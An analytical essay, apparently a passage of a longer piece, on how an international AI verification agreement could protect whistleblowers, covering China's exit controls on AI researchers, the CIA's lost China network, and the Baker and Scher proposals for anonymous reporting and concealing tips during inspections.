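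In late September Bloomberg reported that the government had extended the approval requirement to the spouses and children of some executives at AI and chip companies. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, citing the same report, wrote that officials planned to add more people to the list. The Taiwanese site Newtalk notes that the rules are not a blanket ban and that it is unclear whether they cover the families of everyone on the list.

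All of these reports rest on unnamed sources. The government has published a related regulation, which took effect on September 15. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) says that officials may stop people from leaving if they have broken export control or technology trade rules in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security. Song and Guan (2026), both lawyers, note that a ban requires a violation and that officials may not impose one solely because of someone's job or employer. The regulation therefore does not explain the approval system that Bloomberg described. But it sets no fixed limit on how long a ban lasts, and officials do not have to notify the person in national security cases.

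Chinese officials seem to be limiting travel mainly to keep technology and talent in the country. According to InternetUA, they grew more worried after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, in a deal that China later forced Meta to undo. The limits also make spying harder. A foreign intelligence officer can meet a source far more safely in Singapore than in Hangzhou, and a researcher whose family cannot leave China has a strong reason not to risk spying.

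The CIA has been recruiting publicly. In October 2024 it posted instructions in Chinese, Korean and Farsi on how to contact it securely, and in May 2025 it released two Chinese-language videos showing Communist Party officials deciding to contact the agency. The videos were aimed at officials rather than engineers. In September 2026, however, the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said openly that information held by Chinese AI, chip and biotechnology companies could count as intelligence for the CIA, according to *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. China responded by calling the agency a "bandit," according to the headline of CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026).

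Chinese security officials surely already assumed that American spies were interested in DeepSeek, but Ellis gave them a quotation to cite when they ask a company to watch its researchers more closely.

### The loss of the CIA's network in China

Sources who are exposed can be imprisoned or killed, as some of the CIA's sources in China were. In May 2017 the *New York Times* reported that China had killed at least a dozen CIA sources between the last weeks of 2010 and the end of 2012, and had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 people in all. Officials told the newspaper that the Chinese had shot one source in front of his colleagues in the courtyard of a government building.

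A compromise of the CIA's own secrets, not a public accusation, led to the deaths. Some investigators suspected a traitor inside the agency, and others thought the Chinese had broken into the system it used to communicate with its sources. *Foreign Policy* reported in 2018 that the system's poor design had played a large part. Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer, pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to give defense information to China and was sentenced to 19 years in prison, but prosecutors did not publicly tie him to the deaths.

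The case therefore shows what can happen once a government identifies sources, by whatever route, and how long the damage lasts, but it is weak evidence that publishing intelligence gets sources killed. In July 2023 William Burns, then the CIA director, said the agency was still rebuilding its network in China. An engineer considering talking to a foreign government about a secret AI project has reason to think about those deaths, even if that government promises never to publish what the engineer says.

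### Spies and whistleblowers

A spy secretly gives information to a foreign intelligence service, which decides what to do with it. A whistleblower here means someone who reports a violation to an international body that their government has agreed to let its citizens contact. This disclosure covers only the violation, so it need not include the company's code or the country's other secrets.

An intelligence service hesitates to act on a spy's report partly because doing so could end the spy's reporting. Inspectors have no later reports to lose from someone who reports to them only once, so the main reason for caution is the danger to that person.

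A government that is cheating on a treaty could publicly agree to a whistleblower program and then charge anyone who uses it with espionage, which can carry the death penalty in China. Scher and colleagues point out that neither the NPT nor the IAEA's safeguards protect informants from retaliation by their own government.

Researchers disagree about how well whistleblower programs would work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that such programs and interviews with employees were "likely to be effective" and noted their strong precedent. Baker and colleagues call the programs' effectiveness unclear, because a violator might use only a small group of loyal, closely watched people. The American precedents also differ in who is accused. An employee who reports a company to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates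 financial markets, has the government on their side, but under an AI agreement the government might be the one breaking the rules.

### What the 2025 proposals would do

Baker and colleagues propose hiding whistleblowers among coworkers who have nothing to report. A country would regularly send relevant AI employees to a nearby building that the inspectors had secured. Each employee would stay for the same length of time, so a long visit would not identify a whistleblower.

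Inside, employees could check what their company had declared about their own work. A company representative and an inspector would supervise, but neither could see the screen or keyboard. The inspectors would also compare a digital fingerprint of the declaration with the one they had received, to make sure the company was not showing its employees a different version. An employee who had never heard of a violation might still notice that the declaration was wrong.

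The plan looks practical for a single laboratory. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 listed 470 contributors. If each of them made one 30-minute visit per quarter, the visits would take 235 hours each quarter, or about 30 working days in one interview room. Baker and colleagues concede that sending everyone would be impractical at a company such as the chipmaker TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees.

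Scher and colleagues' full draft agreement would cancel any contract that barred employees from reporting violations, forbid retaliation against them and their relatives, provide anonymous reporting channels, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Several of its other provisions would undermine these protections.

- The employee's home government may oversee interviews "to ensure no misconduct." An employee would be unlikely to report that government's violation with one of its officials in the room.
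- The agreement's technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives, without filtering it. Another clause protects whistleblowers' identities, so a Chinese researcher's name might stay secret. But the Chinese government would apparently receive the substance of the report and could start searching the access logs.
- Either country could block a challenge inspection, because the agreement's executive council must approve one by consensus and both would have seats. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no single country that power.

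The last two problems arise because the United States and China would be both the most likely suspects and the main judges. Scher and colleagues made them judges because neither country would trust a verification system that could hide things from it. One possible fix is to give both governments everything except whistleblowers' reports, which a small staff could keep confidential under a system like the IAEA's. Each government would then have to accept that the staff might know about a violation before it did.

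### Acting on a tip without revealing who gave it

Even if the whistleblower's name stays secret, the laboratory's managers will know that someone has talked if inspectors ask them directly about the secret model. Inspectors have several ways to avoid this, but each has drawbacks.

Routine inspections can provide cover for an informant if they are frequent enough. Suppose inspectors normally examine 10 percent of a laboratory's projects each month, chosen at random. Random selection would lead them to the project hiding the violation one time in ten, while a tip would lead them there every time. If the laboratory's security chief had put the chance of an informant at 5 percent, he should raise it to about 34 percent after the visit. If inspectors normally examined half the projects each month, he should raise it only to about 10 percent.

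If both governments can audit the random draw, inspectors can't secretly add a suspicious project to it, so the agreement would also have to let them choose some projects without giving a reason. They should put the same questions to every project, such as a request for its full list of tests, because a question about one test would reveal the tip. Challenge inspections would provide little cover, because Scher and colleagues limit them to 20 a year in each country and require "credible information" about a violation for each one.

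This cover requires inspectors to have constant access to laboratories that have done nothing wrong. Companies would worry about losing trade secrets, and governments would worry about spying, as Iraq did with UNSCOM. The routine visits also have to be under way before a tip arrives, because a laboratory would have good reason to be suspicious if they began the week after someone contacted the inspectors.

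Inspectors could instead wait for a second source, which would also protect them against a false report. The Curveball case shows the danger of relying on one person whom nobody can question. Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only for allegations that inspectors have independently confirmed, since money could tempt people to invent violations. But a second employee from the same project group does little to hide the first. A different kind of evidence would help, such as a record from the chips showing an undeclared training run. If the violation is a concealed test result, such evidence may not exist.

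Delay can also help protect a source, because more people join the project, others leave the company, and the source may find a safe reason to travel. American, British and French officials could watch the tunnel at Fordow for years because it still had no working centrifuges. Inspectors have much less time with AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After a six-month wait, a violator would need only about 58 percent as much computing to repeat the forbidden run. It might also have already used the first model to build a better one and deleted the evidence.

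Scher and colleagues therefore chose very short deadlines. An accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours, give an explanation within five days, and open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's decision. These deadlines make sense for stopping a dangerous project, but they leave almost no time for the number of possible sources to grow.

Baker and colleagues propose a more gradual response to uncertain evidence. Inspectors could ask for clarification, then examine the suspicious area more closely, and in an extreme case demand that the country turn off some or all of its AI data centers while they investigate. If they first increased checks at every laboratory in the country, the suspect laboratory would have less reason to think someone had informed on it. A shutdown would stop the work without requiring inspectors to prove anything in public, but it would be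 expensive, and the government would certainly ask what had prompted it.

The safest course for the source may be to leave the country before the inspectors act. The inspectors could then use the whole report, including the exact score. But the laboratory would notice the departure, so the inspectors would have to act within days, and they would lose a witness inside who might have told them what happened next. The source's family would also have to leave. If Bloomberg's reports are accurate, some of the Chinese researchers who know most cannot travel abroad without asking the government first.
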